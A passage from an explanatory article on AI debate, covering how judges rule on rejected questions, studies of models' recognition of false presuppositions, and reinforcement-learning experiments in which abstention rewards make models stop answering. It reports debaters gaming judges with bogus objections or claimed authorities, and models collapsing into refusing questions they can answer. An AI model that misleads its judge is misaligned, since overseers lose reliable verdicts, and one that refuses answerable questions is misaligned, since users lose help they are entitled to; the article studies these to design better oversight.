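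Honest traders can also use the new option to hedge against an invalid ruling, as The Block's *The new Augur promises to be faster and simpler* (2020) described. A trader who thinks the answer is No but worries about the wording can buy both No and Invalid shares. If someone buys a lot of Invalid shares, other traders can also take the higher price as a warning. Krug made this point in Finance Magnates' *Scammers are Exploiting a Massive Flaw on Augur*, explaining that a troll would have to bid repeatedly for Invalid and that Augur's software could alert users when this happened.

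In effect, an invalid ruling now makes everyone who bet on the merits lose and rewards those who bet on the defect. Making both AI debaters lose would discourage honest rejections, but a separate bet on whether the judge will uphold the rejection could compensate a debater that points out a real defect. The bet would not protect against a gullible judge, because betting on false rejections is also profitable if b is high enough.

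The new rule also doesn't stop someone from planting a defect and buying Invalid shares before anyone else notices it. Augur therefore kept the validity bond and adjusts its size. Not all platforms have given up the equal payout. CalledIt, a smaller platform, pays 50 cents for every share if a market is invalid, whatever the holder paid, according to its help page *Invalid Markets*. A trader who bought an unlikely answer for 10 cents would make a large profit.

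### Cheap and costly challenges

Augur's first version shows how readily an easy rejection becomes worth abusing. If Krug was right, one persistent person caused most of the trouble. Augur's most important change was that a flawed question no longer earned a bad bet a reward.

Debating competitions have the opposite problem. WUDC describes definitional challenges as incredibly rare and a last resort, and the world-government final shows that a team may let a plainly unreasonable definition stand. Challenges would also be rare if most definitions were reasonable, so their rarity doesn't prove that the deterrent is too strong. But a designer who saw few rejections in AI debates would need to check how many defective questions had gone unchallenged.

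Human debaters also have reputations. They meet the same judges and opponents again, so a team that makes silly objections may be embarrassed and find it harder to win the next argument. An AI judge that sees each debate separately has no record that a debater rejected the last fifty questions. Designers could supply that record, but the judge might then discount a valid rejection too.

Repetition can also make abuse easier. Someone who creates bogus markets can keep trying until one makes money. AI training repeats the game far more often than any human debater could, and it can reinforce a tactic that helps only slightly. A penalty that deters a school debating team may therefore be too small to keep a model from learning the tactic.

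Many of these rules also penalize participants who distort the question. The Prime Minister chooses the definition, the American Government team chooses its case, and an Augur trader can write the question and then bet on it. In AI debate, the question usually comes from a user or an experimenter, so a defect in it may not be either debater's fault. The rules would apply more directly to a debater that rewrites the question to suit its own answer.

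Finally, competitive debating needs both sides to have something to argue, so an American judge should reject "Racism is bad" as a case, even though it is true. But if an AI debater gives an answer so clearly correct that its opponent has no reply, the debate has worked, and the judge should not accept the complaint that there is nothing left to argue.

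## How well judges and models recognise a defective question

Every scoring rule so far depends on a, the probability that the judge upholds a valid rejection, and b, the probability that it upholds a false one. None of the studies discussed here measured either rate in debates where a debater could reject the question, so the 0.8 and 0.2 in the earlier examples are assumptions. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on whether AI judges will declare a tie, whether models notice false presuppositions, and whether a debate can change a judge's mind. It suggests that models often miss defects when they aren't told to look for them and find too many when they are.

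### Taking sides on questions that divide people

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models stay neutral when people disagree about the answer. Its No-Consensus Benchmark draws on ten datasets covering seven kinds of disagreement: moral dilemmas, judgements about causes, ambiguous inferences from text, unsolved questions, matters of taste, public controversies and social norms. Each dataset contributes 43 to 100 questions, each with two possible answers. Where a dataset recorded how people answered, the benchmark generally includes only questions on which no more than 70% chose the same answer.

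The study tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Much stronger models have since overtaken all of them. Each model could give a neutral response in every role. When answering a question, it could call the matter debatable. When judging, it read two opposing answers of up to 100 words and either scored them separately, with equal scores counting as neutral, or compared them and chose one or a tie. In the debates, two copies of the model argued for three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie. The table shows the percentage of neutral responses, with each of the ten datasets weighted equally.

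| Model | Answering | Scoring separately | Comparing answers | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61 | 61 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 33 | 11 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61 | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 29 | 0 | 62 |
| Mistral 7B | 88 | 33 | 13 | 38 |
| All five | 70 | 39 | 6 | 33 |

A model that calls a question debatable when answering it will often pick a side when judging other answers to it. Debate seems to make judges more willing to declare a tie than comparing two written answers does, but the instructions also differed. Judges comparing written answers had to say which assistant had answered better, based on qualities such as helpfulness, depth and creativity, so they could prefer one answer and still think the question open. Judges of debates had to say which answer was correct, and could declare a tie if both were "equally correct or incorrect".

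A judge can also declare a tie without finding fault with the question. When GPT-4o compared one-word answers on matters of taste, it declared a tie 99% of the time, against 22% for full answers. The judges' explanations were mostly about how short and unhelpful the one-word answers were.

On questions where websites give conflicting evidence, GPT-4o took a neutral position 85% of the time when the prompt mentioned that option and 31% of the time when it didn't. So a judge whose prompt never mentions rejecting the question will probably uphold very few rejections.

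Radharapu and colleagues also tried different debaters with the same judge. This had little effect on how often the judge declared a tie, and they concluded that debate judges tend to keep their initial stance. Individual verdicts may still have changed, but the similar rates suggest that neutrality depends more on the judge than on the debaters. However, each debater defended an assigned answer, and none argued for a tie. A debater that showed the judge two readings of the question, each with its own answer, might get a different result.

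### Disagreement without a defect

Many of the benchmark's questions are well-posed, so these percentages don't estimate a. One of its unsolved questions is "Are there parallel universes?" Someone who knew every fact could presumably answer that, so a judge that upheld a rejection of it would be making an error that counts towards b. Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie in 67% of debates on questions like this. A tie may be sensible when the answer is unknown, but it would be worrying if the judge took that to mean the question was defective.

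Other questions in the benchmark do seem ill-posed. "Is it more enjoyable to listen to live music than recorded music?" doesn't specify whose enjoyment matters. Another is about whether Joe caused his son's injury. Joe stops to help an injured person and is late to collect his son from school. A neighbour drives the boy home, and a drunk driver hits the car. People can agree on all of this and still disagree about the answer, because they mean different things by "caused".

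Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that they classified whole datasets as lacking consensus instead of checking each question, and that people may disagree about whether a given question lacks consensus. They also point out that neutrality is sometimes the wrong response to disagreement. For example, whether drinking alcohol is legal depends on the country, but a developer in one country may reasonably want a definite answer because the context makes clear which country is meant.

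### Missed false presuppositions

Studies of false presuppositions come closer to measuring the skill a judge needs, because their questions have a known defect. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, wrote 1,104 German questions that falsely placed a politician at a rival party's conference. One asked whether the audience applauded when the leader of a left-wing party stopped her magic show at a right-wing party's conference. The researchers deliberately made the errors blatant and expected people to reject them directly.

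In Sieker and colleagues' study, which used questions containing a false claim, GPT-4o rejected the claim in 84% of its responses, Llama 3 8B in 16% and Mistral 7B in 2%. (One passage of the paper gives Llama's figure as 50%, but only 16% is consistent with the rest of the breakdown, in which 50% of Llama's responses accepted the claim and 34% were unclear.) Llama's rejection rate also varied with whether the false claim came in a plain question, a negated one or one containing a word such as "possibly". The study included no questions with true presuppositions, so it can't show how often these models would have objected to a sound question.

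Newer models still miss false presuppositions in specialist subjects. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) includes 350 questions about quantum computing with a false premise, such as the claim that Shor's algorithm solves all NP-complete problems. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, followed by GPT-5.2 Pro. It handled 65.7% of these questions correctly, compared with 79.7% of open-ended questions with sound premises. Stronger models have since replaced both and may do better.

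*XYBench* (2026) tests questions that rest on a mistaken idea about how to break down a problem or which method will achieve a goal. These mistakes aren't factual claims that anyone could look up, so a judge could confirm every fact in such a question and still miss the flaw.

### Objections to sound questions

A model that objects to every question will catch every defect, so its detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an on-device language model invented an answer to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises, but wrongly refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions.

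*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compares several methods for catching false presuppositions, testing them on questions with true and false presuppositions. Asking a model the question directly worked best when the presuppositions were true, but the model rarely challenged false ones. When asked to look for false presuppositions before answering, the model caught many more of them, but it also "corrected" many true ones.

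To find the cause, they extracted the presuppositions from the questions and asked models whether each one was true. Even Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 24% of the true presuppositions in a set of questions about facts from Wikidata, an online database, and 69% in a set about cancer. The table puts these results beside the on-device model's, but the tasks differ because Gemini checked one presupposition at a time and the on-device model answered whole questions.

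| Model and questions | Defects missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| On-device model, general questions | 69% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with web search, Wikidata facts | 6% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with web search, cancer | 4% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B without sources, Wikidata facts | 4% | 77% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models tend to reject any presupposition they can't verify. A debater could exploit this by demanding proof of an obscure but true premise. The rule that the rejecting debater must show the defect would help only if the judge applied it. More reasoning may not help. When Gemini 3 Flash reasoned before judging the cancer presuppositions, the proportion of true ones it accepted fell from 31% to 21%, even with web search.

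If a judge ruling on rejections had the on-device model's error rates, no penalty would work with final rejections, because a would be only about 0.31 and it must exceed (1 + b)/2, which is just over 0.5. Gemini's error rates on the cancer questions would meet this condition, but only because a is so high. With those rates, even if an upheld rejection counted as a full win, the penalty for a failed one would have to be more than five times the penalty for an ordinary loss to deter a hopeless debater.

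Wang and colleagues also read 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found false presuppositions in about 13%. If debaters rejected every question in such a mixture, and the judge had Gemini's error rates on cancer questions, about one in six of the rejections the judge upheld would be valid. With Gemini's error rates on the Wikidata facts, 37% would be valid. When Wang and colleagues weighted their own results by the 13% estimate, simply answering the question gave the best overall performance.

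### Disagreement about what a question assumes

These calculations treat each question as either sound or defective, but people don't always agree on which it is. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) collected about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Two annotators read each question and its most popular reply and decided whether the reply exposed a false presupposition, with a third annotator breaking ties. They found one in about a quarter of the questions. Another group had found false presuppositions in only 10% of questions from the same forum, because it didn't count partly false ones.

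One disputed question was "How do executives hold board of director positions at multiple fortune 500 companies?" The popular reply explained that boards meet occasionally and don't run the company from day to day. The person asking may have assumed that directors do run it, or may just have wondered how anyone finds the time. Annotators could agree on what directors do and still disagree about whether the question contained a mistake.

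Yu and colleagues then had two people classify 186 questions as sound or defective. On a measure that gives both kinds equal weight, they scored 85.1 out of 100 with the popular reply to guide them and 70.9 when they searched the web instead. Yu and colleagues examined 44 errors from the web-search condition. Ambiguity about the wording or the asker's assumptions accounted for 34% of them, inconsistent information online for 23%, and disagreement about whether the false presupposition was important enough to correct for 9%.

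A debate might provide an explanation of the defect, as the popular reply did, because the debater who rejects the question has to give one. But many forum users supported the reply, whereas the debater has a reason to invent a defect. If the judge and the question's labeller disagree about what the asker assumed, an apparent false acceptance may not be the judge's mistake.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used 500 sound and 500 defective questions from the same collection. Asked directly whether a question's premises were sound, Qwen2.5-7B gave the sound questions an average score of 0.93 and the defective ones 0.84. In random pairs of one sound and one defective question, the five models tested gave the sound one a better score between 43% and 67% of the time; guessing would give 50%. On SelfAware, a benchmark of unanswerable questions, the comparable figures were 97% to 99%. But SelfAware's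 unanswerable questions differ from its answerable ones in style and vocabulary, so a model can tell them apart without understanding what is wrong. A debate judge could therefore score well on such a test and still do badly on the questions people actually ask.

### Changing a judge's mind about the question

A judge may have to do more than notice a defect unaided. If it started out believing the question was sound, a debater who validly rejects the question has to change the judge's mind. In their October 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues recorded what judges believed before and after each debate, which provides some evidence about how readily judges change their minds. Both debaters accepted the question and defended assigned statements, so the experiments didn't measure a or b.

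Debate made human judges more accurate on average. Carro and colleagues gave some AI judges a correct general belief about the topic in their instructions and gave others an incorrect one. With an incorrect belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell, from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%. With a correct belief, Claude's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%, so debate mostly reinforced the belief it had been given.

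The instructions told the judges to adopt a belief but also to revise it if the debate gave them good enough reasons. Carro and colleagues caution that the judges may have found this contradictory, so some of the results may reflect obedience rather than stubbornness. Similarly, an obedient judge given the single-answer prompt that Arnesen and colleagues used would turn down valid rejections of the question, however well the debater argued for them. Telling the judge to expect defective questions could instead make it find defects in sound ones, as happened with the models that Wang and colleagues told to look for false presuppositions. It would be better to tell the judge that some questions are defective but most are not, though this wording would also need testing.

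Upholding a rejection may also require a bigger change of mind than any Carro and colleagues tested. Their judges only had to switch from one statement to the other, while a judge that upholds a rejection has to abandon both answers, and often an assumption that both debaters shared until one of them objected.

Human judges in these experiments were more accurate when they were confident. After the debates, 61.3% of all their judgements were correct, compared with 75.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgements were that confident. If the same pattern holds for rejections, upholding only those the judge is very sure about should lower b. It would probably lower a as well, so the designers would need to measure both before choosing a confidence cut-off.

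A debate could also have several judges, but it matters how they reach a decision. When Carro and colleagues made three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate until they agreed, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In three-copy panels that didn't have to agree, the only judge with the correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it just 17.7% of the time. If one judge in such a panel noticed a false presupposition, the others might talk it out of objecting. By contrast, discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied judges from 58.3% to 64.3%. With copies of the same model, voting without discussion seems safer.

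Judges can also change their minds too easily. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave models trivia questions with a short note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source". In seven of the eight models, all but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers the model had got right without it. These models were answering questions rather than judging debates, but a debater might get a similar effect by claiming that a verified source denies the question's premise. The judge should give such a claim no weight without seeing the passage from the source.

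### Measuring a and b in debates

To measure the two rates directly, researchers would need questions they know to be sound or defective, and debaters that try to reject both kinds. They could write some of the questions in closely matched pairs, so that the judge can't tell from the wording which one is defective. For example, "In which year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" has a false presupposition, but the same question about Marie Curie is sound, because she won a second prize in 1911. Other pairs should cover ambiguity, missing details and incomparable options, since a judge that is good at spotting false presuppositions may be poor at spotting these other defects.

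Existing datasets could supply more questions, but someone would have to check them. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) draws on FalseQA, a public dataset with 687 answerable questions and 687 with false premises. One question, "How to light and put out the fire at the same time?", originally appeared in both halves. Several people should label each question independently, and researchers should report results separately for the questions the labellers disagree on. Leaving those questions out would overstate the judge's performance.

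In each debate, the researchers would assign one debater to reject the question and the other to defend an answer. The judge should be able to uphold the rejection, turn it down, or say that it can't settle the matter. The third option would keep rejections separate from the ambiguous ties in the No-Consensus Benchmark. The proportion of rejections upheld is a for ill-posed questions and b for well-posed ones. The rejecting debater should be trained with a reward whenever the judge upholds its rejection. An untrained debater may not have found the objections that work best on this judge, so the measured b could be too low.

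In real training, debaters choose when to reject a question, and they may save the move for questions where they have a plausible complaint. Making a debater reject every question removes that choice, so the researchers should also run a second set of debates in which rejection is optional. Comparing the two sets would show whether the debaters' choices make false rejections more or less likely to succeed. The second set should contain a realistic share of defective questions, perhaps starting from the 13% in WildChat, because a judge that finds half of the questions defective may become more willing to uphold the next rejection.

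It would also help to ask the judge about each question before the debate. If it recognises defects just as well without the debaters' arguments, they aren't adding anything, and if it does worse after hearing them, they are misleading it. Researchers could also ask for the judge's view after every speech to see which argument changed it. *SPINE* (2026) uses a similar method to test whether a model keeps correcting a false presupposition under repeated pressure. Using 100 questions from CREPE, it has an AI grader score the strength of the model's position after each reply and check whether the reply still includes the correct fact.

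The test could need hundreds of debates if the judge only narrowly meets the (1 + b)/2 condition. If the true value of a is 0.65 and b is 0.2, the judge passes by only 0.05. Reducing the margin of error to that size, at the 95% level, would take a little over 400 debates on each kind of question. If a were 0.8 instead, about 20 of each would be enough. The researchers would have to repeat the measurement with new questions as training continued.

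## What happens when language models are rewarded for abstaining

The payoffs calculated earlier for debate can't show how a model will respond to them in training. The closest experiments address the simpler problem of training a single model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. Their questions are well-posed and have reference answers, so a model that abstains is admitting ignorance rather than alleging a defect in the question. There is no opponent, only a program or a second model that compares each response with the reference answer. Even under these easier conditions, several teams found that rewarding abstention produced far more of it than they wanted.

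### The penalty for a wrong answer sets a threshold

Many tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 points on average, while an abstention earns 0, so a model scores best by always guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued that this is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. They recommended penalising errors, giving zero or partial credit for abstaining, and telling the model how large the penalty is.

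Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, analyse the usual form of this rule, which pays +1 for a correct answer, -λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model has a chance s of being right, answering is worth

s - (1 - s)λ

on average. Abstaining is worth 0, so the model should answer only when this is positive, which means

s > λ / (1 + λ).

Chow derived this threshold in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input they were unsure of. With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With λ = 4.5, the threshold is 4.5/5.5, or about 82%. A model with a 70% chance of being right should therefore answer when λ = 1, where its expected score from answering is +0.4, and abstain when λ = 4.5, where it is -0.65.

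Unlike a failed rejection under the debate rules, abstaining here is always free, and only a wrong answer costs anything.

### What the ternary reward achieved

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with λ = 1 in *TruthRL*. Their ternary reward of +1, -1 and 0 has become the standard comparison for other methods. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) credits TruthRL with cutting the hallucination rate by 19.1%.

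Other teams have repeated the training and confirmed that it can help. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, used the TruthRL reward on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three collections of factual questions. For comparison, they withheld each original model's least confident answers until it answered as often as the trained one. On average, 26.9% of the trained models' answers were wrong, against 31.3% for the original models.

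However, the trained models were no better at choosing when to abstain than a rule that withholds the original model's least confident answers. The original model would have been wrong on 84.3% of the questions the trained models declined, and on 84.6% of those the rule withheld. The trained models' advantage came from the questions they attempted, because TruthRL's reward had taught them to answer factual questions more accurately, as ordinary training for accuracy also does.

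### When models stop answering

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same ternary reward on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and got much worse results. The table shows the percentage of each kind of response before training, after training with the ternary reward, and after training with an adaptive reward they designed to replace it.

| Model | Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
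|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ternary reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adaptive reward | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ternary reward | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adaptive reward | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 |

The ternary reward removed most of the wrong answers, but it also halved the number of questions Qwen got right. The effect depended on the batch size, the number of examples in each training step, and the table shows one of the milder outcomes for Llama. With a batch size of 64, Llama quickly reached 100% abstention and stopped learning.

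Part of the cause is how the training method compares responses. For each question, the model produces a group of responses, and training makes the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. Early in training, many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answer. Abstaining is then the best response in the group, so training encourages it. Groups that contain both a correct answer and an abstention would favor answering correctly over abstaining, but Gao and colleagues found they were much less common. Once every response to a question is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

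Models can also fail by never abstaining. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Granite 3.3 2B, on open-ended mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model sometimes produces, and before training this one abstained on only 0.03% of the problems, even though its instructions allowed it to. After training with an abstention reward of -0.25, it didn't abstain at all.

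### A small change in the reward

In theory, a developer could get slightly more abstention by slightly raising the reward for it. Zhang and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by training separate copies of Qwen2.5 7B with abstention rewards of -1, -0.9, -0.75, -0.5 and 0. A correct answer always earned +1 and a wrong answer -1.

If abstaining earns x and the model has probability s of being right, it should answer when 2s - 1 is greater than x, so the threshold for s is (1 + x)/2. When x is -1, the threshold is zero and the model should answer every question, and it answered nearly all of them. When x is -0.9, it should decline only the questions on which it has less than a 5% chance of being right. Instead, the proportion of questions it answered dropped abruptly on all three datasets.

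Raising the reward further made little difference. The next table shows the percentage of questions the model answered at three settings, including +0.5, which Zhang and colleagues tested separately.

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Natural Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 25% | 52 | 19 | 74 |
| 0 | 50% | 51 | 20 | 73 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 47 | 23 | 73 |

The model still answered some questions, but it behaved almost the same whether the reward was set for a confidence threshold of 25% or 75%. On PopQA, it answered slightly more often when abstaining earned a higher reward.

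Group normalisation would explain much of this. The training method subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains four wrong answers, which earn -1 each, and one abstention. If abstaining earns 0, the mean is -0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the abstention's normalised score is +2. If abstaining earns -0.9, the mean is -0.98 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so the score is still +2. The division makes an advantage of 0.1 over a wrong answer count as much as an advantage of 1. The push towards abstaining vanishes only when it earns exactly -1, the same as a wrong answer.

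### How normalisation can erase the penalty

Che and colleagues show that the same division can cancel the penalty for wrong answers. Suppose the model now abstains most of the time, and a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one answer. The answer's normalised score is √7, or about +2.65, if it is correct and about -2.65 if it is wrong, whether λ is 1, 4.5 or 9.

The penalty for a wrong answer therefore equals the gain from a correct one. If s is the model's chance of being right, the average push towards answering is proportional to s - (1 - s), or 2s - 1, which is positive whenever s is above 50%. The designers may have set λ = 4.5 so that the model would answer only when s is above 82%, but training now encourages it to answer whenever s is above 50%.

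This applies only while answers are rare. When a group contains several answers, the size of the penalty matters again, and training pushes the model towards abstaining on questions between 50% and 82%. The two effects balance when about one response per group is an answer. How often the model answers these questions therefore depends on how many responses are sampled per group, even though group size is not an obvious way to control caution.

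Che and colleagues confirmed the cancellation by calculating every possible group outcome for four values of λ. They then trained a small decision layer on top of an unchanged Qwen2.5 1.5B. The penalty again made no difference once answers were rare. If λ is 1, the intended threshold is already one half, so the cancellation changes nothing.

### Why the original model doesn't pull it back

Che and colleagues prove that a model can collapse into near-constant abstention even when training replaces normalisation with a simpler method that uses the unmodified rewards. Most people would expect the KL penalty to prevent this. Developers usually add this penalty to keep a model close to the original model's behaviour, and it measures the difference using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model answered nearly everything, the penalty should pull a model that keeps abstaining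 back towards answering.

The proof shows why the pull can be too weak.

1. At the start, the model answers most questions, and on average its answers lose points.
2. Training makes answering less likely. Because the model uses shared internal signals to decide, it also becomes less likely to answer questions it knows.
3. As answers become rare, the learning signal weakens, because only an answer can reveal that answering would have paid.
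4. The pull back to the original model weakens by the same factor.
5. With both forces close to zero, the model stays where it is and answers almost nothing.

The shared factor is the probability of answering multiplied by the probability of abstaining. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. The KL pull equals this factor multiplied by the distance from the original model, measured in log-odds. If the original model answered 90% of questions, that distance is 6.8 at an answer rate of 1% and 11.4 at 0.01%. Between those two rates, the factor shrinks about a hundredfold, while the distance less than doubles.

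A KL penalty calculated in the opposite direction would work better because it grows without limit as the model stops producing the answers the original model would have given. Che and colleagues note that standard training doesn't use this penalty.

The collapse is also easy to miss because the average reward rises throughout. It starts out negative, when the model answers everything and loses points, and reaches 0 when the model always abstains. The rise is quick at first and then slows, so the training curve looks like that of a model that is improving.

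#### The test on language models

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points. The model began each response with a token that committed it to answering or refusing, so the researchers could read off the exact probability that it would answer. They then followed 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well.

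In all three training runs, the median probability of answering one of these questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps, and to 0.00002 or less by step 8,000. The model could still answer most of them correctly, since it got 94% to 97% right when the researchers forced it to respond.

In a matching set of runs, the hard questions gave no reward signal and everything else stayed the same. The median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that losses on the hard questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the learning signal was zero and the KL pull was too small to matter, while the learning signal in the comparison run was still large.

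### Three conditions for collapse

The collapse that Che and colleagues describe requires three things.

- Answering every question loses points on average. Equivalently, the model's average chance of being right is below Chow's threshold.
- The model's decisions on different questions depend on a shared internal signal with a limited range, so a push against answering hard questions also affects easy ones.
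- The model chooses between answering and abstaining as an action during training.

For the models the proof covers, removing any one of these prevents the collapse. If the model could learn a separate decision for every question, for example, it would learn to apply Chow's threshold almost perfectly.

The first condition is the easiest to check. In one of their simulations, the model had a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 20% chance on the rest, so its average was 55%. The model collapsed at λ = 4.5, where the threshold is 82%, but not at λ = 1, where the threshold is 50%.

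Results from Jha and colleagues fit this condition surprisingly well. They trained two models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, using four abstention rewards. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite 3.3 2B answered 46.8% of questions correctly and Qwen3 4B answered 67.5%.

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite abstained | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
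| -0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| -0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite's abstention jumped as soon as the threshold passed its original accuracy. Qwen's accuracy was above all four thresholds, and its abstention rose more gradually. Jha and colleagues don't make this comparison, and their test set had only about 100 questions. Their data also include a counterexample. After they fine-tuned Granite to say "I don't know" on the questions it had got wrong, and then trained it with the same kind of reward, it abstained on less than 10% of the exam questions even with the threshold at 55%. Losing points on average seems to make collapse possible but not certain.

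The condition is fairly common. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 leaderboard on which at least 33 of a little over 36 frontier models scored below zero with λ = 1. Those models are now old, but the condition can still arise because developers who want to teach abstention will naturally choose questions that their model often gets wrong.

#### A late recovery

Gao and colleagues describe the collapse into abstention as irreversible. The theory from Che and colleagues implies that a model can escape, but that this can take extremely long. Their largest experiment, a single training run of Qwen2.5 7B, gives an example. With the option to abstain, the model was fairly cautious from the start, answering only about half of the questions it could get right. It still collapsed within ten steps, and for about 6,000 steps it answered such questions roughly once in 10,000 attempts.

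Then, between steps 6,300 and 7,900, the model started answering again. Its median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so it still abstained on many questions it could have answered correctly. The smaller model showed no recovery in 8,000 steps. One run isn't enough to tell how common recovery is, and few developers would keep training for thousands of steps while a model refuses to answer.

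### Adjusting the reward to the question

Some fixes keep abstention as an action but reward it only when the model seems unable to answer correctly. Gao and colleagues designed an adaptive reward that depends on the whole group of responses to a question. If at least one is correct, abstaining earns -1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is correct, abstaining earns +1.

Training with the adaptive reward has two stages. In the first, half of the data uses a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so abstaining gets no more reward than a wrong answer. In the second, all the data uses the adaptive reward. After training, both Llama and Qwen gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones on Natural Questions. But when the first stage used only the plain reward, Llama stopped abstaining and never started again, because it no longer produced any abstentions for the second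 stage to reward.

The adaptive reward also has a weakness: it counts a question as known after a single lucky guess. If the model has a 10% chance of being right and produces eight responses, at least one will be correct 57% of the time. In those cases, abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer, even though each answer had a 90% chance of being wrong. This may be why the model trained with the adaptive reward gave more wrong answers than the one trained with the ternary reward.

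Pan and colleagues use the model's success rate instead of a single correct answer. Suppose that, among the responses that attempt an answer, a proportion s is correct. They argue that by abstaining the model avoids an expected loss of 1 - s and gives up an expected gain of s, so the abstention reward should be

(1 - s) - s = 1 - 2s.

This reward for abstaining, 1 - 2s, is +1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and -1 if all succeed. The threshold stays at one half, because abstaining is worth more than answering, which is worth 2s - 1, only when the success rate s is below 0.5. The signal is stronger, however, because the gap between answering and abstaining is twice as large as under the ternary reward.

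Group normalisation caused trouble here too, because a larger reward for abstaining on a hard question raises the group's average and so reduces the credit for the rare correct answer. When Pan and colleagues added the extra reward before normalising, accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3% and their measure of abstention quality barely improved. They therefore normalise the ordinary ternary rewards first, then add 1 - 2s to the score of each abstention.

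The evidence that this adjustment helps is thin. Training used one random seed and ran for 20 steps on 656 questions. The adjusted version beat the ternary reward on 17 of 31 test datasets, and average accuracy was essentially unchanged. Adding the adjustment at 30% strength made both abstention and accuracy much worse, which suggests that the method is sensitive to small changes. The method also can't correct a model that has already collapsed into always abstaining, because if every response in a group is an abstention, there are no attempts from which to calculate s, and the method makes no adjustment.

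### Training under several stated thresholds

Kalai and colleagues recommended telling the model the penalty for an error. A model that learned to use this information could be more cautious about medicine than about trivia without separate training for each. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3 14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026).

Each prompt stated a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earned 1 - t, a wrong one lost t and an abstention earned 0, which is the λ rule on a different scale. The model was trained at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% and tested at 65% and 85%, which it had not seen. A comparison version was trained on the same prompts, but its rewards used a threshold of 75% whatever the prompt stated.

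On TriviaQA, the version with matching rewards averaged 0.009 points per question, barely more than the 0 it would have earned by always abstaining. It beat the comparison version by 0.036 points, but the 99% confidence interval ran from -0.022 to 0.084, and in one of the three training runs it did worse. The model also didn't respond much to the stated threshold. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the proportion of questions answered by 2.0 percentage points with matching rewards and by 2.2 without them.

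One possible reason, according to Terven and colleagues, is that when every response in a group is an answer, changing the threshold changes all the rewards by the same amount. The differences between the rewards stay the same, so the model learns nothing about the threshold. They also trained on only 504 questions. Models may still be able to learn to follow a stated threshold, but this experiment gives no good reason to rely on that as a fix.

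### Always answering and reporting a confidence

Che and colleagues recommend taking the choice to abstain out of training. The model has to answer every question and report a probability that its answer is right. After training, the developer sets a threshold, and the system shows the user an answer only if the reported probability is above it.

To make the reports honest, the reward uses a proper scoring rule. Their choice is the Brier rule, which gives

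1 - (outcome - report)²,

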